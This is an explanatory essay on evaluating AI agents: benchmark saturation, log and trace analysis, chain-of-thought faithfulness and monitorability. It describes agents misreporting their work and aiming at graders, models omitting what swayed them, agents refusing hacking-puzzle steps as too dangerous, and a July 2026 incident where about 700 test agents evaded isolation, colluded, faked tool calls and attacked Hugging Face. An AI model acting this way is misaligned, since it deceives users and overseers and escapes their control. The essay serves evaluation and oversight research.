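A suite stops distinguishing between agents once they solve nearly everything in it. This is called *saturation*, and it can happen even when the suite has many tasks, because only tasks near the limit of an agent's ability are informative. Tasks that are too hard for every agent don't distinguish between them either. For example, every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx, so those tasks can't show which model is best at law.

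METR plots each agent's success on its suite against the time the tasks take a person, fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point accurately, METR needs some tasks that the agent solves and some that it doesn't.

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Only 5 take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. For a model at that level, about 220 of the 228 tasks are on the easy side of the crossing point. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

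The problem had begun earlier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That model's apparent leap over its predecessors could therefore be partly noise. As the hard tasks run out, the result also depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

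Adding tasks of the right length helps narrow the interval. In January, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But long tasks are expensive, so evaluators may have very few. METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An evaluator can learn a lot by studying an agent's work on five hard problems, but an agent that passed three of them would score 60% with a standard error of 22 percentage points.

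METR has since published a larger update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents new evaluations of public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are still improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check, so a single average over both kinds of task would hide the difference between them.

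### Old scores and new versions

Replacing a saturated suite breaks the connection with earlier scores. METR's January update shows by how much, because METR tested 14 of its 33 models again on the new version. Here are two of them:

| Model | Old version (170 tasks) | New version (228 tasks) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the "1106" release) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |

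GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old version of the suite and 59 times on the new one, though neither model had changed. Comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one gives 25 times, which is wrong on either version. The estimated doubling time for leading models' time horizons since 2023 also changed, from 165 days on the old version to 131 on the new one.

METR had also changed the software that runs its tests, but found that this had little effect. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two versions share most of their tasks, their estimates should have agreed more closely than the intervals suggest.

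The remedy is to run some old agents on the new version of the suite, as METR did. Suppose the shop adds 20 fraud cases to its 100 tasks, and a new agent scores 84% on the larger suite after the old agent scored 90% on the original. The shop should run the old agent on all 120 tasks before drawing a conclusion. If the old agent is no longer available, the shop can compare the two agents' scores on the original 100 tasks, provided that nobody has changed those tasks, their graders or the environment.

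## What does a trace record, and what does it leave out?

A score of 60 out of 100 doesn't show why the agent failed the other 40 tasks. To find out, the shop has to read the traces. Here is an invented trace from one trial of the kettle task, shortened to eight entries:

| | Entry | Record or testimony |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluation harness loads the policy, the tools and a fresh database, then passes on the customer's message: her kettle is broken, she wants her $80 back, and she gives her postcode | Record |
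| 2 | Reasoning text: find the order, then check her identity before paying | Testimony |
| 3 | Call to the order lookup tool, which returns order 1042: a kettle, $80, paid and delivered | Record |
| 4 | Call to the identity check with her postcode, which returns a match | Record |
| 5 | Reasoning text: the kettle is under warranty and cost less than $100, so a refund is allowed | Testimony |
| 6 | Call to the refund tool for $80 on order 1042, which returns "accepted" | Record |
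| 7 | Closing message: "I've checked your warranty and refunded your $80" | Testimony |
| 8 | The harness saves the final database, with one $80 refund on order 1042, along with what each grader saw and its verdict (pass) | Record |

Entries marked "record" are events the harness logged as they happened. Entries marked "testimony" are the model's own account of what it was thinking or had done. The harness logged that the model wrote those words, but they may not be true. In this trial, the agent claims to have checked the warranty, but none of its three tool calls returned anything about a warranty. The refund is correct and the trial passes, even though the agent told the customer something false.

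Records have limits too. Entry 6 shows that the refund tool returned "accepted", but not whether the customer got her money. Entry 8 shows that the graders passed the trial, but they could be wrong. Testimony can also be useful when it's mistaken. Entry 5 suggests that the agent thinks refunds depend on a warranty. The shop's policy never mentions one, and nobody would have guessed the agent's mistake from the tool calls.

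Evaluators differ in how much they save. In Anthropic's API, the transcript is the list of messages at the end of the run, which wouldn't include the final database or the graders' verdicts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system, which can include timestamps, error codes, file operations and network requests.

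### What may be missing

The shop can conclude that the agent never checked the warranty only if the log contains every tool call. Logs are often less complete than they look:

| What may be missing | How it could mislead the shop | What the log should save |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that the provider hides or summarises | A two-line summary leaves out the agent's doubts about the customer | Whether the text is raw, a summary or withheld, and how many reasoning tokens the model used |
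| Context that the scaffold drops during a long run | The agent seems to ignore a limit that it can no longer see | The exact input to every model call, and when and how the scaffold shortened it |
| The work of sub-agents (agents that the main agent starts and instructs) | The trace contains "identity confirmed" but not how anyone confirmed it | A full trace for each sub-agent, with its instructions and what it sent back |
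| Instructions that the provider adds | A rule the shop never wrote makes the agent refuse a refund | The whole prompt if it is visible, and otherwise the exact model version and the provider's ID for the request |
| Effects that a program doesn't print | A script prints "done" after refunding three orders instead of one | File operations, network requests, and the environment before and after |
| Communication between trials | An agent follows a note that an earlier trial left in the database | Which trial wrote and read each shared file, and which version |

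Anyone who tests Claude or OpenAI's reasoning models through the ordinary API can't see the models' full reasoning. Anthropic's documentation says that developers see only a summary of Claude's reasoning. The full reasoning comes back encrypted, so a developer can return it with the next request but can't read it. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Mythos Preview doesn't return even the summary unless the developer asks for it.

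*Reasoning models* explains that reasoning tokens aren't visible through OpenAI's API, although customers pay for them and they take up space in the context. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company shows users only summaries for safety reasons. Anthropic's *extended thinking* gives a similar reason, preventing misuse.

The shop can use its bill to estimate roughly how much of the reasoning is missing. Both companies charge for the full reasoning, so if the shop pays for 3,000 tokens of reasoning and sees 50 words, it has seen only a small part. The shop should also save the encrypted copy, since the provider might agree to decrypt it if something went badly wrong.

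A log can mislead an evaluator when context is lost from either the model's prompt or the log itself. The log may still contain the policy after the scaffold has dropped it from the prompt. The reverse has also happened in Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. The institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fault, fixed on 6 October, that could drop the task from the recorded conversation after a forced compaction, so graders and human readers no longer saw what the agent was supposed to do. Another fault, fixed on 25 October, changed logged messages if the agent later edited them, so a log entry could differ from what the model had received.

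The main agent's final context can leave out most of what happened in a run. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. The scaffold also condensed the main agent's context eight times.

Instructions are hard to reconstruct because they come from several places. Kirgis and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the benchmark told agents to abstain from some answers, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged them to return as much as possible. An evaluator who has both prompts can spot the conflict. If the provider had supplied one of the prompts and the evaluator couldn't see it, the agent would have looked disobedient.

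Evaluators can also overlook text that is in the trace. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents comply with harmful requests, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was being tested. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered this only later.

The last two gaps are about what agents do outside the conversation. On 28 October, UK AISI fixed a fault in Inspect that let agent commands bypass the transcript. A harness that logs every command may still not record what the resulting program did, so it also needs to monitor the environment.

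Communication between trials is harder to reconstruct. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude read the git history left over from earlier trials. The later trial's log could show what Claude read, but not how it came to be written. Such exchanges are difficult to trace even within one run. Pilditch and colleagues matched the files that agents read with the agents that had written them, and found 922 links across 131 separately logged sessions. They couldn't determine the purpose of 558 of the links, and a link doesn't show that the reading agent used what it read.

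Missing evidence can also make a count taken from a trace hard to interpret. A model judge labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by activity and gave only two the label "hypothesising". The agent may have come up with few ideas. But the judge could give each output only one main label, so it may have missed ideas that appeared alongside other work, or the agent may have done its thinking in reasoning that the log doesn't contain.

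### How to analyse a log

Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps for studying logs systematically instead of browsing them for interesting moments. Suppose the shop thinks that occasional timeouts in its refund tool are making its agent look worse than it is.

The shop should first define its question, such as whether the score reflects the agent's capability, whether that capability will carry over to real customers, or whether the agent did anything unsafe. The question determines how much evidence the shop needs. If it is looking for agents that delete the orders table, a few confirmed cases are enough, and it should accept many false alarms to avoid missing one. To estimate how much timeouts lower the score, it has to keep both false alarms and missed cases rare.

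Next, the shop should check that the record is complete enough to answer its question. A log that omits tool errors is no use for studying timeouts. To decide whether an agent cheated, the shop would need every instruction the agent received.

The shop then has to validate its labels against human labels. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a broad question, reading some traces, and narrowing the question into a rubric with definite conditions. Once the rubric is final, people should label a held-out sample so the shop can see how often the model judge is right.

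Finally, it should *relate the labels to outcomes*. Suppose the tool timed out in 40 of 200 trials. The agent passed 20 of those (50%) and 128 of the other 160 (80%). The ratio of the two pass rates, known as a risk ratio, is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625. The timeouts may not have caused the extra failures, since timeouts might be more common in long conversations, which are harder anyway. The shop could test whether they did by making the tool time out in randomly chosen trials.

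This last step can also show that a worrying behaviour had little effect on the score, as with cheating that almost always fails.

### Tools for reading thousands of traces

Few evaluators can read every trace. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. Several free or commercial tools now help evaluators search traces, including Docent and Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. These tools run *scanners*, which look for a pattern using either simple code or a language model.

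Dubois and colleagues advise reading some traces by hand before writing a scanner. They suggest looking at runs that ended close to a limit, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut.

Mohl and colleagues give the example of agents that did unexpectedly badly on hacking puzzles. Low-scoring traces showed that some agents had declined to carry out key steps, often because they considered them too dangerous. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many different ways. A refusal scanner therefore needs a language model that can recognise refusals without those words. A refusal is scored as a failure even if the agent could have solved the puzzle. They also cite an earlier UK AISI study of 6,390 traces in which one model refused about 30% of its tasks.

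Language models are unreliable scanners. Mohl and colleagues wrote scanners that use language models to look for four faults in benchmarks: answers that the agent can find, tools that fail, answers that are easy to guess, and unclear instructions about answer format. Measured against human labels, the scanners' F1 scores ranged from 0.74 when GPT-5.4 looked for guessable answers to 0.14 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for tool failures.

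Many of the errors arose because the scanners didn't know what the benchmark's designers intended. For example, scanners flagged missing software in CORE-Bench, whose designers had left it out on purpose. The true accuracy may also be lower than these figures, because the human reviewers could see the scanners' output when they labelled the test traces, which might have made them more likely to agree with it.

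The scanners still found real faults that random checks would probably have missed. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent has to run three scripts and report the labels on the final plot. The labels also appear in the plotting script's code, so an agent copied them from there without running anything.

An evaluator who finds no faults also needs to have read enough traces to draw a conclusion. Suppose 5% of the shop's traces contain a fault and a human reader notices 80% of those. Each randomly chosen trace then has a 4% chance of producing a finding, and the chance of finding nothing in 75 traces is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. So if the reader finds nothing in 75 traces, the shop can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% have the fault. With a scanner that notices only half of the faults, it would need about 120 traces. These are Mohl and colleagues' assumptions, and they are too optimistic for some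 of their scanners. One scanner for tool failures caught only 17%.

### The τ-bench Airline audit

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on the airline part of τ-bench. They had results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all in the same simple scaffold. Their main measure was pass^5 (success in all five trials).

They started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, especially those on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Both patterns suggest that the task is at fault. After using these cases to write a rubric, they had two model judges read the logs, the policy and the expected answers, and decide whether the grader should have accepted the agent's work. The researchers then checked every task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks:

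- In nine, the expected answer was inconsistent with the airline's policy, for example because it required a cancellation that the policy forbids.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. In one of these, the customer went off course and booked a new flight.
- In eight, there was an error in the database, a tool or the grading. In one, the customer's date of birth in the answer key didn't match the one the tool returned.

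When they excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 of the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark had understated the agents' capability by about half.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because excluding tasks also changes the mix of tasks. The excluded and remaining halves have 25 tasks each, so the average score on the excluded tasks must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%. Agents almost never passed those tasks five times in a row, so removing them necessarily almost doubled the score. The increase doesn't show how the agents would do on repaired versions of those tasks. They would score 40% on the full set if they did as well on the repaired tasks as on the others, but 30% if they scored only 20% on the repaired tasks.

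The 40% could also be too high because the judges' rubric covered only failed runs, so they couldn't use it to find tasks that wrongly pass an agent. Many of τ-bench's airline tasks have this fault and pass an agent that gives only empty responses.

The audit also shows why people need to check the judges. GPT-5 caught 92% of the tasks that the researchers considered faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96%. But only 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged were on the researchers' list, as were 24 of the 33 that Sonnet 4.5 flagged. People don't fully agree either. A team at Amazon had audited the same 50 tasks, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41.

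The researchers also used the logs to measure how easily customers could talk each model into breaking the policy. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. The researchers used a model judge to look for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

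A pass rate doesn't show this kind of difference, because an agent that gives up and one that pays out both score zero on the task. But the second costs the shop money, and customers will try again once they learn it works. The evidence is limited, since 13 tasks with five trials each would give only 65 conversations per model, and the simulated customers may be more or less persuasive than real ones. The shop should run its own version of this test before it chooses a model.

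### Is log analysis worth the trouble?

Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that evaluators should just build better benchmarks, since most of the faults that logs reveal are in tasks and graders. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.

They are right about that, but better benchmarks would leave less work for log analysis. Mohl and colleagues reviewed a published checklist of 30 requirements for sound tasks and graders, and thought only 11 were particularly suitable for checking with traces. Others are easier to check directly, such as whether the task states which software versions to use. Faults in the scoring code may never show up in a trace. Evaluators should therefore fix what they can find by reading the task files, then use traces to look for what they missed.

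Another objection is that only outcomes matter in the real world, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected shortcut has still shown capability, and evaluators can test for safety separately. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave later, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not happen again. This reply is convincing for refunds, as the agent that skips the identity check shows. It is less convincing when people need only the result and can easily check it, as with the solution to a puzzle.

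One of their examples is an agent that might consider deceiving its evaluators and then answer honestly, which would leave the outcome unchanged. The example is weaker than it looks because a log could reveal the agent's deliberation only through the reasoning text, which may be hidden or summarised and may not reflect what produced the answer.

The best-supported objection is that model judges reintroduce the faults that log analysis is supposed to find. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is cheaper and more informative than running more trials. But in their own audit, about a third of GPT-5's flags were wrong. The cost advantage may also shrink as runs grow to hundreds of millions of tokens.

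Pilditch and colleagues add that analysts can choose among many reasonable judges, rubrics and ways of dividing a log, and may reach findings that others can't reproduce. Saving the judge's prompts and answers helps, but it doesn't make the labels correct. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 label each output five times. All five labels matched for 82% of the outputs, but the researchers had no human labels to check them against.

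The objection is therefore a good reason not to publish a model judge's percentages without human checks, but it doesn't justify leaving the traces unread. If a judge flags 35 of 50 tasks as suspicious and 23 of those are faulty, someone who checks only the flagged tasks has 15 fewer to check and misses only two faulty ones.

### Should evaluators publish their traces?

Publishing traces lets outsiders check a score. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs with their results, and Kirgis and colleagues think developers should do the same when they report scores for a new model. Other researchers can also use the logs to answer new questions without paying for new runs. For example, Pilditch and colleagues could study the paper-writing agent because the team that evaluated it shared its data.

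Developers have three main reasons to keep traces private. A successful trace contains a worked solution, which could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the benchmark. Traces can also reveal trade secrets, such as the prompts in a company's scaffold, and personal information if the customers are real. Traces from tests of hacking or biology might also contain dangerous instructions.

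Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. This seems the best arrangement for most tests, but the developer shouldn't choose which traces the evaluators see, because it could leave out embarrassing ones without the evaluators knowing. The developer should at least publish the number of trials it ran, so that outsiders can check that they have received a trace for each one.

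Summaries are a poor substitute for full traces. Mohl and colleagues describe BenchGuard, a system that uses language models to look for faults in benchmarks. On one benchmark, giving a model the full traces raised the share of known faults it found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On another, where only summaries were available, the results were inconsistent. This evidence is weak, but the difference makes sense because whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters before anyone knows what went wrong.

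The shop can publish more than most evaluators because its simulated customers have no privacy to protect. It could release a task's traces once it stops using the task, because leaked answers would then do no harm. Conversations with real customers should stay private, though an outside auditor could read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

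## Can a trace show why the model acted as it did?

In one trial of the kettle task, the agent looks up order 1042, refunds $80 and tells the customer that her money is on its way. It never checks her identity. Just before the refund, its reasoning text reads, "The kettle cost $80, which is within the limit, so I can refund it." The shop can see what went wrong, but it also wants to know why, so that it can stop the agent from repeating the mistake.

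"Why" can mean three different things here:

- The *triggering event* is whatever happened earlier in the run that led to the result. For example, the scaffold may have dropped the policy from the prompt just before the refund.
- The *stated reason* is the one the model gave, in this case that the price was within the limit.
- The *internal cause* is whatever inside the model produced the call to the refund tool.

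A complete log is good evidence of the triggering event, and it contains the stated reason unless the provider hides the reasoning text. It doesn't contain the internal cause. The reasoning text is testimony about that cause, and at least three explanations fit the testimony in this trial:

| Explanation | What the agent did | What the shop should fix |
|---|---|---|
| It misread the policy | It took the identity check to apply only to refunds over $100 | The wording of the policy |
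| It forgot the check | It had read the rule forty messages earlier and didn't use it | The scaffold, which could repeat the rule before each refund |
| It aimed at the grader | It guessed that the grader reads only the orders table, so it didn't bother with the check | The grader, and perhaps the choice of model |

All three lead to the same tool calls and final database, and a model could have written that sentence about the price in any of them. A more specific sentence, such as "the policy requires a check only above $100", would be evidence that the model misread the policy, but only if the model writes down what actually influenced it.

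Many researchers assume that a trace can show why the model acted as it did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought (244 of 1,000) also treat it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

### Planting a clue

Nobody can directly observe why a model gave an answer, so researchers who study faithfulness introduce a possible reason. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the clue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the clue.

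The method goes back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They either suggested an answer in the prompt or arranged the worked examples so that an answer's position served as a clue. The models' answers shifted towards the clue, but their reasoning text didn't mention it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simplest account of reasoning text, in which the question determines the text and the text alone determines the answer.

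Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study that tested six kinds of clue on two models trained to reason at length. When a clue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning texts that left out the clue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not show that an explanation was complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote that they saw no clues in the question while their answers followed one.

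Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a clue and once with each of six clues, for a total of 41,832 runs. One clue only reordered the options and had little effect. The other five added text to the question, and in about a third of those runs the model switched to the suggested answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning text showed that the answer depended on the clue:

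| Clue | Runs in which the answer switched | Share that acknowledged the clue |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
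| *All five* | *10,276* | *69.7%* |

The models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably better.

These figures don't show that reasoning text has become more faithful since Anthropic's study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in that study and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his clues were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed.

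Results depend heavily on the judge, even when the text is identical. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. On the same 10,276 runs, it gave 82.6%, compared with 69.7% by Claude's method. When the clue was a professor's opinion, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by Claude's. The methods probably differ partly because a keyword search accepts any mention of a professor. A model that writes "a professor suggests B, but I'll work it out myself" and then answers B has mentioned the clue without admitting that it mattered.

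Anthropic's study also included a test in which training led models to exploit clues like the grader clue more often. Young reports that those models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Despite the 77.7% figure for the grader clue, an agent that learned in training to satisfy graders may therefore do so without writing anything about graders.

### What a missing clue can prove

This design is strong because the researchers add the cause themselves. If a clue changes the answer and the reasoning text doesn't mention it, the text is missing a cause of that answer. A few of the switches may be due to chance, since Young ran each question only once without a clue, but chance can't plausibly explain thousands of them.

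The design doesn't show that any statement in the text is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Each answer depends on far more calculations inside the model than a short text could list.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this idea on three small models. The clue test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced each of those texts with an ellipsis and checked whether the model's answer changed. In many settings it changed more than 20% of the time, and in one it changed 60% of the time. In those cases the text had helped to produce the answer, although it didn't mention the clue. They also found that a clue can influence the answer through the text without appearing in it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead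 a model to write down only the arguments for B and then choose B because of them.

I think they are right about the distinction, but it doesn't help the shop much, because an incomplete explanation of the skipped identity check may leave out the part the shop needs.

When Zaman and Srivastava gave Google's Gemma model 16 attempts at a question with the professor clue, it mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90% of the time. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts would do almost as well (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and someone investigating a particular refund has only one trace of it. When the clue was in the metadata, or was a pattern of black squares next to the suggested answer, extra attempts made the model hardly more likely to mention it.

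The clue test also can't show that a model hid anything. Young found words related to the clue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that the models recognise the clue's influence and suppress it in their answers. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out nearly everything in the reasoning. The experiment wasn't designed to detect a motive for the omission. Even so, an evaluator who sees only an agent's closing message will miss most of what the agent acknowledged in its reasoning.

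### When the model has to write it down

The clues in these experiments are easy to use. A model can get from "a professor believes the answer is B" to B without any intermediate steps, so it may not need to write anything about the professor.

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes. If a harder task takes more steps than that, the model has to write down its intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the process that produces the answer, so a reader sees some of the real computation. The text may leave things out, but it can't be only an explanation made up afterwards, because the model needed it to reach the answer.

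This is the best argument for taking reasoning text seriously, and METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a version of it. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, not as a narrative of the model's reasoning. It also asks whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, which is an easier question than the one the clue experiments test. Based on its own experiments, METR answers that it "might".

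Suppose the shop limits each customer to $300 in refunds a year, and the agent has to add up thirty past orders. The running total will probably appear in the reasoning text. If the agent leaves out one order and then approves a refund it should have refused, the shop has very likely found the cause. Skipping an identity check takes no calculation, so the agent had no need to write down why it did so. Reasoning text is therefore least useful for questions like the shop's about the missing check.

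The argument has two weaknesses. First, a model could need the text without using the words in their ordinary sense. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that models can encode reasoning in text that a human reader wouldn't understand. Second, "too hard to do without writing" depends on the model, and a calculation that one model has to write out may be easy for its successor.

The second weakness may become more serious as developers change how models work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped Transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times so that it can do more calculation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the technique further and eventually build models whose reasoning people couldn't read at all. They weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning.

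### Better behaved and harder to read

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) separately reports that Astra has lower *monitorability* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning text and actions can detect the behaviour they are looking for. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

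Astra's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. It also says monitorability is lower at most output lengths, so shorter outputs don't fully explain the drop.

OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which evaluators told the model to avoid detection, which is not how it normally works. The company has seen no evidence that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. Still, OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. Gizmodo points out that some of OpenAI's own researchers had warned of this in a 2025 paper they co-wrote, which called monitoring reasoning text valuable but "fragile".

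A model can therefore behave better and be harder to read at the same time. Suppose two agents each aim at the grader in 10 of 100 trials. The first agent's reasoning text shows this in 8 of those trials, and the second's in only 4. After the shop removes the trials it caught, the first agent aimed at the grader in 2 of its remaining 92 trials (2%), and the second in 6 of its remaining 96 (6%). A trace that looks innocent is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior when it comes from the second agent.

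### Why did 700 agents attack Hugging Face?

The largest public attempt to work out AI agents' motives from their traces followed OpenAI's security incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that was not part of any task.

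Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the test's scorer, and less an attempt to steal the answers.

The investigators had much better records than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Most transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

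To study motives, they took the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. Sol gave each agent a label for every reason that appeared in its reasoning text:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
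| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

These counts barely separate the two main motives. Of the 100 agents, 97 had one of the top two labels and 89 had the other, so at least 86 had both. METR's conclusion therefore depends more on a further step, in which Sol picked one primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30. METR says it was often unclear which of these two motives applied, since an agent might seek another agent's records to learn how the scorer had treated them.

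The agents' actions are stronger evidence than the labels. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They could have submitted those answers and passed, but they held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Since they already had the answers, they had little reason to steal them but good reason to find out how the scorer worked.

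The reasoning text also seems to have been fairly candid. Many of the agents looked for ways to alter the record of their actions, but they showed no apparent interest in altering their reasoning. METR isn't sure why. The agents also had to write a lot down in this case, because they were carrying out complicated plans over several days.

METR is open about the limits of its analysis:

- The investigators had no time to check the motive labels carefully.
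- Sol made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.
- About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on Sol. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but couldn't rule it out.
- Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. The ones METR found were small and obvious tests.
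- The agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

The 100 agents weren't a random sample of the 700 either. Agents that joined at the busiest time may have acted more by copying other agents than the ones that started the attack did.

The report's strongest evidence is about triggering events. Many of the tasks were impossible (ExploitGym's developers estimate 30–40%), which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. That search led some of them to the message board, where one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials. The report is also good evidence of the agents' stated reasons, but it has much less evidence about internal causes. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, and the investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. One researcher told them that the agents had learned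 in training to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why so many joined in, whatever reasons they wrote down.

One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave two reasons, and the trace doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. I take METR's "primarily motivated" as a summary of what the agents wrote, with good support from what they did.

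### The chimpanzee and the swan

In the 1970s, several teams of scientists tried to teach sign language to apes. In the most famous story from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The story also doesn't include all the times she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

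*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) warns that research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend) could repeat the mistakes of the ape researchers. It argues that they were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory to test. A researcher who searches thousands of transcripts for a sinister sentence will probably find one, but it may reveal as little about the model as the swan anecdote did about Washoe.

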